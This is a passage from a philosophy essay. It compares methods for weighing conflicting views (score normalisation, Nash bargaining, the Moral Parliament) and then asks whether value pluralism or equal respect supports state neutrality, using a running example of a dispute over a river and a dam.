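In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) propose rescaling the scores before adding them. They write mainly about one person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they think their arguments also apply to disagreements between people. In a footnote, they speculate that a government might use the method to weigh goods that seem incommensurable, such as economic development and the environment. Their guiding idea, the "principle of equal say", is that views with equal weight should have equal influence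 on the decision. For a single person, a theory's weight is her credence in it, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true. Anna and Ben each have a weight of one.

There are several ways of rescaling. Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst option the same for everyone. Variance normalisation makes the variance of everyone's scores the same, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. This has the same effect as equalising the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Suppose Anna and Ben score four plans:

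| Plan | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wild river with a small water intake | 10 | 1 |
| Fully wild river | 10 | 0 |
| Quarry | 0 | 0 |
| Dam | 0 | 10 |

Both sets of scores have a range of 10, so range normalisation divides every score by 10. The intake then gets 1.0 from Anna and 0.1 from Ben, so it wins with a total of 1.1 to the dam's 1.0.

Under variance normalisation, the arbiter divides each person's scores by their standard deviation. Anna's mean score is 5 and each of her scores is 5 away from it, so her standard deviation is 5. Ben's mean is 2.75 and his standard deviation is about 4.21. The intake now gets 10/5 + 1/4.21, or about 2.24, and the dam gets 10/4.21, or about 2.38. The dam now wins, although Anna's and Ben's original scores have not changed.

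The two methods differ because Ben gives only one plan a high score. Most of his scores are close together, so his standard deviation is smaller than Anna's, and dividing by it makes his preference for the dam count for more. Anna likes half the plans, so variance normalisation reduces her influence.

Now suppose an engineer submits a second dam design, and Anna gives it 0 and Ben gives it 10, the same scores they gave the first. The standard deviations become about 4.90 for Anna and 4.75 for Ben. The intake gets 2.25 and each dam gets 2.11, so the intake wins, and Ben loses because the engineer added another option he favors.

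Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects to variance normalisation partly because he thinks adding a duplicate option shouldn't affect what one ought to do. Voting theorists have a related condition, independence of clones, which is meant to stop similar candidates from splitting the vote. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, say that only a small family of known voting methods satisfies it.

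Range normalisation gives the same result with one dam or two, since a duplicate doesn't change anyone's best or worst score. But it is very sensitive to extreme options. If someone adds a plan to run a motorway along the riverbed, which Anna scores −10 and Ben 0, Anna's range doubles to 20, so the gap between her scores for the intake and the dam counts half as much as before. After rescaling, the dam wins by 1.5 to 1.1. Adding a motorway that nobody wants has changed the winner from the intake, which Anna prefers, to the dam.

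### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reject range normalisation because of a different example. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. The absolutist theory treats almost everything as either permissible or forbidden, so a single lie takes up its whole range. Range normalisation therefore makes the lie as serious for that theory as ten billion lives of agony are for utilitarianism. Sophie would have to tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

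Variance normalisation gives less influence to theories that divide options into two groups, because their scores are very spread out for a given range. Anna's scores at the river have this pattern because she likes two of the plans and dislikes the other two. Variance normalisation therefore gives her less influence than range normalisation does, even though she isn't a fanatic.

There are also two formal arguments for variance normalisation. The first begins with a view that gives every option the same score. Such a view has no influence on the decision, because adding its scores never changes which option wins. One could therefore measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from being all equal. Suppose the arbiter plots each view's scores as a point, with one axis for every option, and measures the straight-line distance to the nearest point where all the scores are equal. That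 distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so she must use variance normalisation to give every view the same distance.

This argument depends on how she measures distance. If she adds the differences along each axis, she gets a method based on the average distance from the median score. If she looks only at the largest difference, she gets range normalisation again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance most natural, because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that it isn't obviously right.

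Their other argument starts from voting power, which is the chance that a person's vote will change the result before anyone knows how the others will vote. They adapt it by asking what a view would gain from a tiny increase in its weight. Two conditions then lead to variance normalisation:

- The expected gain, measured by the view's own scores, should be the same for every view, when we know nothing about how the rest of the weight will be divided.
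- The arbiter must measure this gain on the same scale that she uses to make the decision.

They prove that no other method of rescaling satisfies both. If she counted only how often the extra weight changed the result, and not how much was at stake, she would get a different method, which equalises the average gap between any two options. They think stakes should matter, since a utilitarian cares far more about getting her way when a million deaths are at stake than when a pinprick is.

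The second argument is better because it connects the mathematics to people's wish to get their way when it matters to them. But both arguments start from a definition of equal say and derive the method that produces it. Neither shows that Anna and Ben ought to have equal say in that sense. Suppose the river is the centre of Anna's life and Ben would mildly prefer a dam. After rescaling, his mild preference has the same variance as her passionate one, so the arbiter ignores a difference in strength that someone who cared about them both would probably want to know about.

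Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors mention a possible reason to ignore how strong preferences are. Otherwise, a person with enormously strong preferences could control every decision, which seems unfair to everyone else. They also consider the objection that only people, not theories, can be treated unfairly. This objection has less force in the river example, where the parties are people. Still, fairness to people might mean giving more say to the person with more to lose, in which case equal say would be unfair.

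They would also object to the river calculation above, because it rescales the scores using only the available plans. They call this the "narrow" approach and prefer a "broad" one, which uses all the decisions a person might face, each weighted by its probability. Under the broad approach, Anna could care more about rivers than about car parks, and the second dam would matter less. They show that the narrow approach can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A in three separate decisions.

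Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors acknowledge that the broad approach is much harder to use. The arbiter would need to know how the dam compares with everything else Ben might ever care about, and how likely all those other decisions are. For a single person, they propose using the probabilities she had before learning anything. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on her past credences. The difficulty is greater with two people, because Anna and Ben may have started with different probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reply that anyone who combines different people's preferences needs to fix one set of probabilities anyway. That is a fair answer, but the arbiter still has to decide which set to use.

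### Bargaining

The arbiter could instead ask what Anna and Ben would agree to, without rescaling anyone's scores. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such problems in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. If Anna and Ben would get *x* and *y* at that point, and *a* and *b* under an agreement, Nash recommends the agreement that maximizes the product (*a* − *x*)(*b* − *y*).

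Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing 10 units of something they both value, and neither gets anything if they can't agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). An equal division makes the product of their gains 5 × 5 = 25, while 6 and 4 would give only 24, so they should take 5 each. Now suppose that Anna would get 4 units without an agreement and Ben would still get nothing. The largest product is (7 − 4) × (3 − 0) = 9, so Anna gets 7 and Ben gets 3. Anna keeps the 4 she could have had anyway, and they share the remaining 6 equally.

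Nash proved that only this solution satisfies four conditions. The parties shouldn't settle for one outcome if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they should do equally well. Removing an option they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change their choice. And it shouldn't matter what units each person uses for scoring. If Ben multiplies all his scores by ten, every product becomes ten times as large, so the same agreement still has the largest product. The arbiter can therefore use Nash's solution without comparing the strength of Anna's feelings with Ben's. A second dam makes no difference either, because it adds nothing that Anna and Ben couldn't already have agreed on.

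But the result depends heavily on the disagreement point. If the river stays wild unless they agree, Anna already has 10 and will accept only the intake, which keeps her at 10 and gives Ben 1. If Ben may build unless they agree, he already has 10 and will accept only the dam. If disagreement leads to the quarry, they both start from 0. The intake then has a product of 10 × 1 = 10, and every other plan has a product of 0. If they can also agree on a lottery, a 5/9 chance of the intake and a 4/9 chance of the dam raises the product, giving Anna an average score of about 5.6 and Ben 5.

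Nash's solution is even-handed only about what the parties can gain from agreeing, not about what they bring to the negotiation. Ben may have no complaint about getting 3 units if Anna's 4 are savings from her own work, but he has a very good one if they are what she could take from the valley by threatening to block the road. Two parties who have to live with each other may reasonably take their bargaining power as given, but an arbiter who is supposed to care about them equally needs a reason to do so.

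### A parliament of moral views

Newberry and Ord combine lotteries and bargaining in a procedure called the Moral Parliament. Nick Bostrom first suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Like the work on equal say, it was meant for one person who is unsure about morality. She imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

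In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in a view that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10% in a view that counts all animals, and 20% in a view on which eating pork is always wrong. The pie is her favourite dish, so the largest group of delegates wants it. But 60 of the 100 delegates strongly object to the pie, and 10 of those object to the clams too. Nobody objects strongly to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, though most would have preferred something else.

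The delegates compromise because of how they vote. Under what Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting, an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. A majority therefore can't ignore a minority, because any vote against the majority's plan might be the winning one. Under plurality voting, a group with 51% of the delegates could do as it liked. The lottery is the disagreement point in the delegates' bargaining. They know it will decide the outcome if they fail to agree, and each group's bargaining position depends on its size.

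To avoid leaving Kira's dinner to chance, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should negotiate in the belief that a lottery will follow, but that she should then choose the option with the most votes. Because the delegates are imaginary, she can stipulate that they never find out. The arbiter couldn't do the same with real citizens, who would notice after a few votes that the largest group always won.

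Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament can find compromises that adding scores tends to miss. Suppose someone proposes small turbines in the river, and Anna and Ben each give the plan 4. Adding their scores will never pick the turbines, however the arbiter weights them, because either the intake or the dam will always have a higher total. A parliament might choose the turbines, but only if its delegates dislike gambling with the river. Delegates who cared only about their average score would prefer an even lottery between the intake and the dam, which gives Anna 5 and Ben 5.5. Disliking the gamble seems natural for people with deep moral commitments, but it's an assumption about the delegates, not part of the parliament's rules.

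Newberry and Ord discuss other weaknesses of the procedure. If the delegates consider two options at a time, their votes can form a cycle, as Anna, Ben and Carla's did with the river, the dam and the quarry. There is also no accepted view about how a real parliament should work, so fully specifying the imaginary one may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

### One decision at a time

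Newberry and Ord also point out that if the delegates take decisions separately, they may end up with a series of decisions that is worse by every theory's standards than another series they could have had. Gustafsson makes a similar objection to several methods that avoid comparing how much is at stake on different theories, including range and variance normalisation in their narrow forms.

In his main example, a person has 50% credence in each of two theories. She is about to learn of a new argument that will make one of them slightly more credible, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between two options. The first is worth 5 according to the theory that the argument supports and 1 according to the other theory. The second is worth 4 according to both. Since there are only two options and the theories rank them in opposite ways, range and variance normalisation give both theories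 the same influence per unit of credence. She therefore follows the slightly more credible theory and takes the first option.

Suppose the argument will raise her credence in one theory to 60%. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it has the same expected value if the second theory is true. If she had planned to take the alternative whichever theory the argument supported, the expected value would have been 4. So she follows a plan that is worse according to both theories, and she could have known this before she heard the argument.

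Something similar can happen to the valley. Suppose it faces two decisions, and in each it can choose a compromise that Anna's supporters and Ben's supporters both score 4. On the first question, Anna's side scores the alternative 5 and Ben's side scores it 1, and slightly more of Anna's supporters than Ben's turn up. On the second, the scores are reversed, and slightly more of Ben's supporters turn up. If the arbiter rescales the scores and adds them each time, both compromises lose. Each side ends up with a total of 6 instead of the 8 it would have had from the two compromises.

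Gustafsson argues that no method can avoid this without comparing the theories, unless it lets a choice depend on options that are no longer available. He considers making one plan at the start and sticking to it, but finds it strange that a person should ignore new moral evidence because of a plan she made before she had it. A fixed exchange rate between the theories would solve the problem, because she could then see that a loss of 3 on one theory matters more than a gain of 1 on the other, but he thinks any such rate is arbitrary. He concludes that adding up values at an arbitrary but constant rate may still be the best method.

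His objection to sticking to a plan seems weaker when the parties are people. If Anna's side gives way on the first question in return for a promise about the second, Ben's side has an ordinary reason to keep that promise even after the first question is settled. Legislators often trade votes this way. They can avoid the worse outcome without agreeing on a common unit of moral value, provided they foresee both decisions and trust each other. Newberry and Ord similarly think the problem shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together. But if it considered every decision in a person's life at once, no one could work out what it would decide.

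### Four choices in every rule

Before the arbiter can use any of these methods, she has to decide who counts. Giving every view an equal say is different from giving every person one, since a thousand people may share Ben's view. It also requires her to decide what counts as a separate view. Newberry and Ord describe a person who has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally between ten versions of it, and 10% credence in egoism. If this person follows the single most credible theory, they have to follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. Anna's supporters could similarly split into walkers, anglers and botanists to claim three shares. Giving each person one share would prevent this, but the arbiter would still have to decide whether to include the town downstream and the people who will live in the valley in fifty years.

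She also has to decide which options go on the list. If she lets anyone propose a plan, some people will propose plans they don't want. Under variance normalisation, Ben would gain by adding a second quarry to the original four plans, although he and Anna would both score it 0. The dam's lead over the intake would grow from 0.14 to about 0.26. If she writes the list herself, she has to judge which plans are serious and which are really the same.

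Then she has to choose a scale, and people may adjust their scores to take advantage of it. Under range normalisation, Ben's favourite option loses to the intake by 1.1 to 1.0. If he falsely scores the intake at zero, its total drops to 1.0 and it ties with the dam and the fully wild river. Rescaling protects her from someone who exaggerates all his scores by the same factor, but not from someone who misreports one of them.

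Finally, she has to decide what happens if Anna and Ben don't agree, which affects who has less to lose by holding out. If Anna and Ben accept her answers to all four questions, the loser will find it hard to say the rule was biased. But Ben may think the town downstream should have had a vote, and Anna may think nobody should be free to build on a river without permission. They can disagree about this before anyone scores the options, and no rule for adding scores will settle it.

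## Whether value pluralism supports neutrality

The arbiter could defend herself by telling Anna and Ben that wild rivers and electricity are both worth having, and that she shouldn't take a side because no true ranking puts one above the other. Many liberals have reasoned in roughly this way, and most of them took the idea from the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

### Berlin's thesis

Berlin wrote about pluralism in many essays but never gave a definitive statement of it. Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, finds four claims in these essays: goods differ in kind, they may conflict, they are sometimes incommensurable with one another, and they are in some sense objective. The third claim allows that many comparisons between goods are easy. Pluralists deny that they are relativists because they hold the fourth.

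Goods can conflict within one life or between the members of a society. Baltzly (2014), in *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism*, observes that James Bond can't combine his career with the full benefits of a quiet family life. Someone in a modern democracy who wanted to live by the courtly virtues of a medieval aristocrat might have the character for it, but that life depended on a social hierarchy that the rest of his society has abolished.

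Berlin's evidence was mostly experience. In a passage quoted in Galston's *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, Berlin argues that nobody can guarantee in advance that all true values fit together, so we have to rely on ordinary observation, and we observe people sacrificing one ultimate end to another. This is good evidence that goods conflict but weaker evidence that they are incommensurable, since a person may find a choice hard only because she doesn't know enough about the options.

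### Incommensurable, incomparable and on a par

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls values incommensurable if they can't both be reduced to a common measure. Two options are incomparable if there is no ranking between them, not even as equals. The difference matters because people can often rank things without a common measure. The arbiter may be sure that saving a village from flooding is better than saving one pleasant picnic spot, even though she couldn't say how many picnic spots would equal a village in value. Some philosophers, including Raz, use "incommensurable" for what is here called incomparable, which has caused much confusion. Bourke distinguishes the terms because he thinks incomparability would make reasoning about a choice impossible, whereas people can usually explain their choices between incommensurable goods.

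Suppose the arbiter really can't rank the wild river and the dam. If the two were exactly equal, one extra pair of kingfishers would make the river better than the dam. But most people who couldn't decide before would still be unable to decide after hearing about the kingfishers. So the river and the dam don't seem to be equal, although neither seems better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has proposed that such options may be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equal. Her main argument starts with a dam that could light only a single bulb, which would clearly be worse than the wild river. Suppose we improve it one bulb at a time until it is as good as Ben's dam. Chang thinks that adding one bulb could never make two comparable options incomparable. If she is right, Ben's dam is comparable with the river, and since it is neither better, worse nor equal, the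 two must be on a par.

Critics suspect that the argument goes wrong in the same way as the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing a single grain never seems to make a difference, yet removing enough of them leaves no heap. John Broome attributes the hard cases to vagueness: it is indeterminate whether the river is better than the dam, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald.

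The implication for neutrality is the same whether the river and the dam are incomparable or on a par, because in both cases the arbiter has found no reason not to choose the dam. If they are incomparable, she can't decide between them by comparing them. If they are on a par, she has compared them and found that either choice is reasonable.

### Pluralism and the fact of disagreement

People have long disagreed about how to live, even when they are well informed and mean well. Baltzly calls this the "fact of diversity" and lists several explanations for it. One view may be right and the others mistaken. All of them may be mistaken, because there is no truth about the good life. Or several may be equally valid, as pluralists believe. We can't tell from the disagreement alone which explanation is correct.

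Charles Larmore made the same distinction in his essay "Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement" (1994), where he complained that liberals often confuse the two ideas. Pluralism is a theory about the nature of value. Reasonable disagreement is what we should expect when people think freely and carefully about how to live, and they disagree about whether pluralism is true, among other things. Anna can accept the arbiter's claim that reasonable people take Ben's side and still be certain that he is wrong, but she can't accept the claim that no true ranking puts wild rivers above electricity without giving up her own view.

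### The argument from pluralism to liberty

William Galston, an American political theorist, has given the fullest recent version of the argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. There are many objective goods, which differ in kind, and no one can put them all in a single order.
2. So no one way of life, based on one ordering of goods, is best for everybody.
3. So reason doesn't require anybody to adopt a particular ordering.
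4. So nobody may impose one. A policy that relies on, promotes or commands a single conception of the good is presumptively illegitimate.
5. So people should be free to live by their own understanding of what gives life value, unless the state can justify a restriction.

Galston calls the freedom in the conclusion "expressive liberty" and thinks of it as the free exercise of religion, extended to non-religious convictions. He accepts that the state may limit it to coordinate people's activities, defend itself, and prevent great evils such as tyranny and mass starvation, so the state needn't tolerate a cult that practises human sacrifice. Within those limits, his state would come close to neutrality of justification.

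Some critics reject the argument because they doubt pluralism itself. Talisse (2011), in *Value Pluralism and Liberal Politics*, finds the arguments for pluralism lacking and doubts that it is a promising view of morality. A monist can offer an explanation of the experiences Berlin described. Even if happiness is all that matters, the arbiter may agonise over the river because she can't predict which plan will make people happier. This doesn't explain why some choices stay hard once we know all the facts, but it is difficult to be sure that we ever do.

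Even if pluralism is true, it leaves a lot of room for ranking. In *Liberal Pluralism*, a review of Galston's 2002 book of that name, Green points out that Galston claims only that some values are incommensurable, and the ones we can compare may be those that matter most in judging political institutions. Galston argues that if there are no overriding values, democracy can't be one. Green agrees that democracy has limits but thinks pluralism doesn't prove it. He adds that we don't need a common measure to prefer an arrangement that is better than another in some respects and worse in none. If one dam would flood less land than another and produce more power at the same cost, the arbiter can reject the worse dam without weighing land against power.

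Monists can also accept that no way of life is best for everybody. A monist who cares only about happiness can say that one man will be happiest in a monastery and his brother in politics. If that claim were enough to establish a presumption of liberty, the argument could be made without mentioning incommensurable values.

The step from "reason doesn't require this ordering" to "nobody may impose it" is the weakest. In *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, Arneson (2009) denies that pluralism creates any presumption in favour of liberty, so he thinks Galston wastes his time asking how to limit that presumption. If an official sends a young man to a monastery when the young man would have preferred politics, and the two lives are incommensurable, the official hasn't ranked them wrongly, because reason permits either ordering. The young man has a complaint, probably a very good one,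 but it doesn't depend on pluralism, because he would have the same complaint if the official had sent him to a demonstrably better life.

A pluralist might reply that the official has given him something worse, a good life that he didn't choose. Raz takes this line. According to Thomas Nagel's 1994 review of his essays in the London Review of Books, Raz believes that a way of life gains greatly in value when a person freely chooses or accepts it with other options available. That gives the state a reason to leave people free, but the reason comes from a view about the value of choice. A monist who thought that people are happier in lives they have chosen could say much the same, and a pluralist who valued obedience more highly could deny it.

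For a pluralist, liberty is also only one value among others. If nobody can rank all goods, a society that gives up some liberty for solidarity or piety may be choosing as reasonably as one that does the opposite. Bourke calls this the "priority problem" and thinks it undermines most attempts to derive a politics from pluralism. A theorist who gives one value priority seems to contradict the pluralism he started from. Boutland (2017), who tries to rescue the argument for liberalism, reports that Talisse and Matthew Moore both make this objection.

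Galston can answer that a presumption isn't a ranking. He compares it to the ethics of W. D. Ross, who held that some considerations create duties that only powerful reasons can override. On this account, the state can owe an explanation for restricting liberty even if liberty isn't the highest value. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help him much, because a presumption decides the cases that other reasons don't settle, and those are the cases that interest pluralists. If the state must favor liberty whenever incommensurable goods leave the question open, liberty has a privilege that solidarity and piety lack. A review of *Liberal Pluralism* in The American Prospect made a similar complaint about Galston's principle that the state should accommodate diversity as far as it feasibly can. Galston otherwise recommends weighing complex considerations, the reviewer wrote, but this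 principle "places a heavy thumb on one side of the scales".

Galston's account of constitutions raises a further difficulty. He describes a constitution as an authoritative partial ordering of values, which selects some goods as benchmarks for later laws. He also says that among the constitutions that secure order and basic decency, no single ordering is rationally preferable to all others. So a founding generation may impose an ordering that reason doesn't require, and later generations will have to live under it. Galston would presumably say that people need some constitution or other, and that this need overcomes the presumption. But then the fact that reason permits other orderings doesn't always make it wrong to impose one.

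The argument works better with another premise, that it is wrong to force people to do things without a justification they have some reason to accept. Pluralism then contributes modestly, by removing one justification an official might offer, that his way of life is better than theirs. But the argument now depends mostly on the added premise, which concerns how we should treat people. Someone who believed in one best way of life could accept that premise too.

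### Freedom where only one plan can succeed

Even a sound presumption of liberty would not help much in the river case, since the arbiter can't tell whose freedom to protect until she knows whose river it is. Baltzly objects more generally that pluralist liberals' theory gives the state no guidance when legitimate but incompatible values conflict. His examples are same-sex marriage and the teaching of "intelligent design" in biology classes.

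Raz found a direct conflict in the first of these. Nagel reports that Raz thought legal recognition of same-sex marriage, even if it was a good idea, would end the existing kind of marriage, since being exclusively heterosexual was part of its essence. If some people do aim to live in a society where marriage has that meaning, the state can't give both them and same-sex couples what they want, even if one doubts that a couple's marriage changes its nature when other couples marry. Pluralism may explain why we should regret the loss on either side, but it doesn't show which outcome is neutral.

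### Gray's conclusion and the replies to it

The British philosopher John Gray drew the opposite conclusion to Galston's. Berlin had combined pluralism with support for negative liberty, or freedom from other people's interference. *From Value Pluralism to Liberal Pluralist Politics* (Galston, 2002) sets out Gray's case that the two are incompatible. On Gray's view, if we take pluralism seriously, we won't let liberty override every other good, and we will accept that people can flourish in lives of habit, tradition or obedience to authority, and that states organised to protect such lives can be legitimate. Liberalism would then be one respectable form of society among others, with no authority over them.

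To see how much of this follows, suppose we can give each of three societies one score out of ten for personal liberty and another for solidarity, but can't compare liberty scores with solidarity scores.

| Society | Personal liberty | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 8 | 3 |
| Traditional | 4 | 7 |
| Police state | 2 | 2 |

A pluralist can't call the traditional society worse than the liberal one just because it has less liberty. So far Gray seems to be right. But she can condemn the police state, because it does worse than either of the others on both counts, and Green's point about arrangements that are worse in every respect therefore applies. The number of illiberal societies she can't call worse than the liberal one depends on how many resemble the traditional society, which can't be learned from the definition of pluralism.

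According to Green, Galston replies that Berlin cared mainly about one part of negative liberty, freedom from imprisonment, which includes the freedom to leave a way of life one can no longer accept. People may choose narrow or deluded lives for themselves, but they may not force others into them or stop those who have lost the faith from leaving. So Galston would let a strict religious community ignore many liberal rights internally, provided that its members have an effective right to leave, not merely a formal one.

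This principle is attractive, but most liberals would want it whatever they thought about pluralism, which is a problem for it as a reply to Gray. Galston asks why one person should agree to serve simply as a means to another's well-being. That is a good question, but it relies on the equal standing of persons rather than the variety of goods. An elder could accept that there are many incommensurable goods and still think that a community's survival matters more than any one member's exit.

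Green also doubts that Galston applies the principle consistently. Galston treats the ritual circumcision of infants as an unproblematic use of expressive liberty, but Green sees a difference between deciding to cut one's own body and deciding to cut someone else's. He sees the same difference between leaving school and taking another person out of school. Galston says parents deserve authority because they usually understand their children better than officials do, but this would be just as good a reason to trust parents if there were only one kind of value.

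George Crowder, the other leading pluralist liberal, relies less on tolerance and more on autonomy. In *The Problem of Value Pluralism*, he argues that we can derive norms of diversity, personal autonomy and inclusive democracy from the concept of pluralism itself. His argument from diversity is that if many goods are genuine, we should take them all seriously and therefore prefer a society in which people can pursue more of them. His argument from autonomy is that people who face conflicts between goods need to think for themselves, since no formula settles those conflicts.

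It isn't clear how to count diversity, though. Monks might run one valley, warriors another and poets a third, with each group keeping the others out. If all three valleys became liberal, each would contain more variety, but the three might come to look rather alike, and nobody could live in a society devoted wholly to prayer. Crowder could answer that a person lives in only one valley, so she benefits only from the variety within her reach. But he would already be putting the individual's opportunity to choose ahead of the survival of the monks' society, and Gray had asked why a pluralist should do so.

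The argument from autonomy has a similar gap. It shows that someone must use judgement when goods conflict, but not that everyone must do so for himself. A villager may sensibly leave hard questions to a wise aunt. Weinstock's *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* concerns the dispute over whether liberals should base rights on autonomy or on toleration, in which pluralism is one of the main issues. The objection to basing rights on autonomy is that putting one value above the others denies the pluralism this position claims to start from.

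Gray also faces the priority problem. He recommends *modus vivendi*, terms on which people with opposed values can live together in peace. But peace is one good among many, and some people have preferred martyrdom or glory. In *Pluralism, Relativism, and Liberalism*, Moore (2009) examines arguments for a limited *modus vivendi* alongside arguments for liberalism, since both are arguments that pluralism makes one kind of politics morally preferable.

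Bourke hopes to do better by arguing from what we can know and how we should decide, without first ranking liberty or peace above other goods. He concludes in favor of constitutional rights and a democracy with a lot of public deliberation. Someone who values solitude or has little free time might object that deliberation is also a good, and that there can be too much of it.

Pluralists' disagreements about politics are evidence on whether pluralism supports neutrality. Starting from what looks like the same thesis, Galston argues for a state that mostly leaves illiberal groups alone, Crowder for a state that promotes autonomy, Gray for a truce, and Bourke for a deliberative democracy. Bourke thinks they disagree partly because they mean different things by "pluralism". They probably also combine it with different further values, and their political conclusions roughly match those values.

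Some of these conclusions aren't neutral in any ordinary sense. Baltzly notes that Crowder calls his liberalism perfectionist and that Galston calls his "comprehensive", Rawls's word for a theory that relies on a wider view of morality or human life. Baltzly worries that a state with such a theory will be more willing to interfere in churches and clubs that aren't run on liberal principles. Pluralists also think the line between good and bad is objective, so a pluralist arbiter has to decide which aims are good before she can treat any of them alike. She may find a good in Anna's aim and a different one in Ben's, but probably none in Carla's wish to see Anna lose.

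### Pluralism as one more contested doctrine

Many people believe in a highest good, which a Christian may hold is union with God and a classical utilitarian may hold is happiness. Neoh writes in *Value Pluralism in the Political Form of Roman Catholicism* that if God is one and is the ultimate source of values, then all values are ultimately unified, which pluralists deny. Baltzly concludes that pluralism has limited appeal as a public philosophy because so many citizens of any diverse society hold views that contradict it.

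Nagel turns this into a dilemma in his review of Raz. Raz wanted a multicultural society that would embrace many communities "and belongs to none of them". He thought liberals should support religious fundamentalists as members of such a society, because their communities give people one good form of life among others. But fundamentalists believe theirs is the only true way, which Raz thought was mistaken. Nagel asks how they could accept a political framework on this basis, except to protect themselves while they are weak. If the framework depends on pluralism, one group is imposing its view on the rest, so the society does belong to somebody. If it depends on an idea of right that people can accept whatever they think about the good, then liberal rights are not just the means to well-being that Raz claimed they were.

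Despite his earlier criticism of the original position, Nagel here prefers Rawls's approach to Raz's. He claims only that its narrower foundation can win over more people, not that it is completely neutral. People also disagree about whether everyone has a right to equal treatment, and he admits that any defence of liberalism will impose toleration on some who reject its basic values. The advantage is therefore one of degree, though it could be large. A devout Catholic who could never accept that her faith is one good option among many may readily accept that the state should treat her and her Buddhist neighbour as equals.

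Galston doesn't think pluralists need to hide their doctrine to avoid giving offence. A political philosopher can assert that a claim is true and fundamental to a just society without requiring every citizen to agree. He mentions that new American citizens affirm their loyalty to the Constitution, not to the Declaration of Independence with its self-evident truths. Disrespect, in his view, begins when the state uses force to silence dissenters. This may be a good answer to the charge of disrespect, but it doesn't answer the charge of taking sides, since a state can treat people respectfully while officially contradicting their beliefs.

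In *Value Pluralism and Monotheism* (2014), Crowder tries to reduce the conflict itself by arguing that believers in one God can be pluralists as long as they don't insist that their faith is superior to all others. He points to parts of the interfaith movement whose members regard many religions as roughly equal in value. He thinks this attitude, where people can achieve it, may be more stable than toleration, which uneasily combines disapproval with restraint. Neoh attempts another reconciliation, for Catholics, using the idea of a *complexio oppositorum*, or union of opposites, which the German jurist Carl Schmitt found in the political form of the Roman Church.

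Crowder is surely right that some monotheists are pluralists, and his point about stability is plausible. But the condition he sets is demanding. Someone who believes that salvation comes only through Christ, or that the Quran is God's final revelation, thinks his faith is superior in the way that matters most to him. If he has to give up that belief before pluralism can include him, he has to change his religion, or at least a large part of it. The believers who can easily accept Crowder's condition are mostly those who were already close to pluralism.

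The same thing happens on a small scale in the valley. Suppose Anna thinks that nothing matters more than wild nature, and Ben is a utilitarian who has worked out that the dam will make people happier. When the arbiter tells them that wildness and happiness are both genuine goods and that neither outranks the other, she contradicts them both. She favours a third opinion over both of theirs, even though she doesn't favour either of them over the other, and she will use that opinion to justify a procedure that binds them both.

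She could withdraw the remark and say only that Anna and Ben are reasonable people who disagree. Neither has to deny that. But their disagreement doesn't by itself mean that she should stand aside. An engineer who believes a dam is unsafe doesn't have to be neutral about it just because another competent engineer disagrees. The arbiter would have to explain why a disagreement about the good is different, and why Anna and Ben are entitled to a decision that doesn't depend on which of them is right. Liberals usually answer that she owes them such a decision because they are persons.

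## Whether equal respect requires neutrality

People who say that the arbiter owes Anna and Ben equal respect may have any of four things in mind.

| What she respects equally | What she owes Anna, Ben and Carla |
|---|---|
| Their standing as persons | The same rights and protection, whoever they are |
| Their welfare | The same concern for how well their lives go |
| Their capacity to reason | Her reasons for the decision, and a serious hearing for theirs |
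| Their aims | The same weight for the wild river, the dam and Anna's defeat |

Giving people equal standing doesn't require giving their aims equal regard. The arbiter can give Ben as long a hearing as Anna, protect his house from Anna's angrier friends, and still think the dam is a mistake. This is clearer with Carla, who can have every right that Anna has even if the arbiter gives no weight to Carla's grudge.

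Concern for people's welfare can even be a reason to hope that their aims fail. If the dam would flood Ben's own farm, or if Carla's grudge is making her miserable, someone who cares how their lives go may want them to lose. And an arbiter who respects Carla's capacity to reason will probably argue with her, which would be pointless if all aims deserved equal regard. So deriving neutrality from equal respect requires a further argument. Dworkin's argument starts from people's standing and welfare, and Larmore's from their capacity to reason.

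### Dworkin's argument

Dworkin distinguished treating people as equals from giving them equal shares of something. His example was a parent with two sick children and one dose of medicine. If one child is dying and the other is merely uncomfortable, the parent doesn't show equal concern by tossing a coin. Dworkin thought that governments owe their citizens treatment as equals, and in "Liberalism" he argued from this to neutrality, roughly as follows:

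1. A government must treat its citizens as equals, with equal concern and respect.
2. Citizens have different conceptions of the good.
3. If a government prefers one of these conceptions, because officials think it better or because a larger or more powerful group holds it, the government fails to treat everyone as an equal.
4. So political decisions must be independent, as far as possible, of any particular conception of the good.

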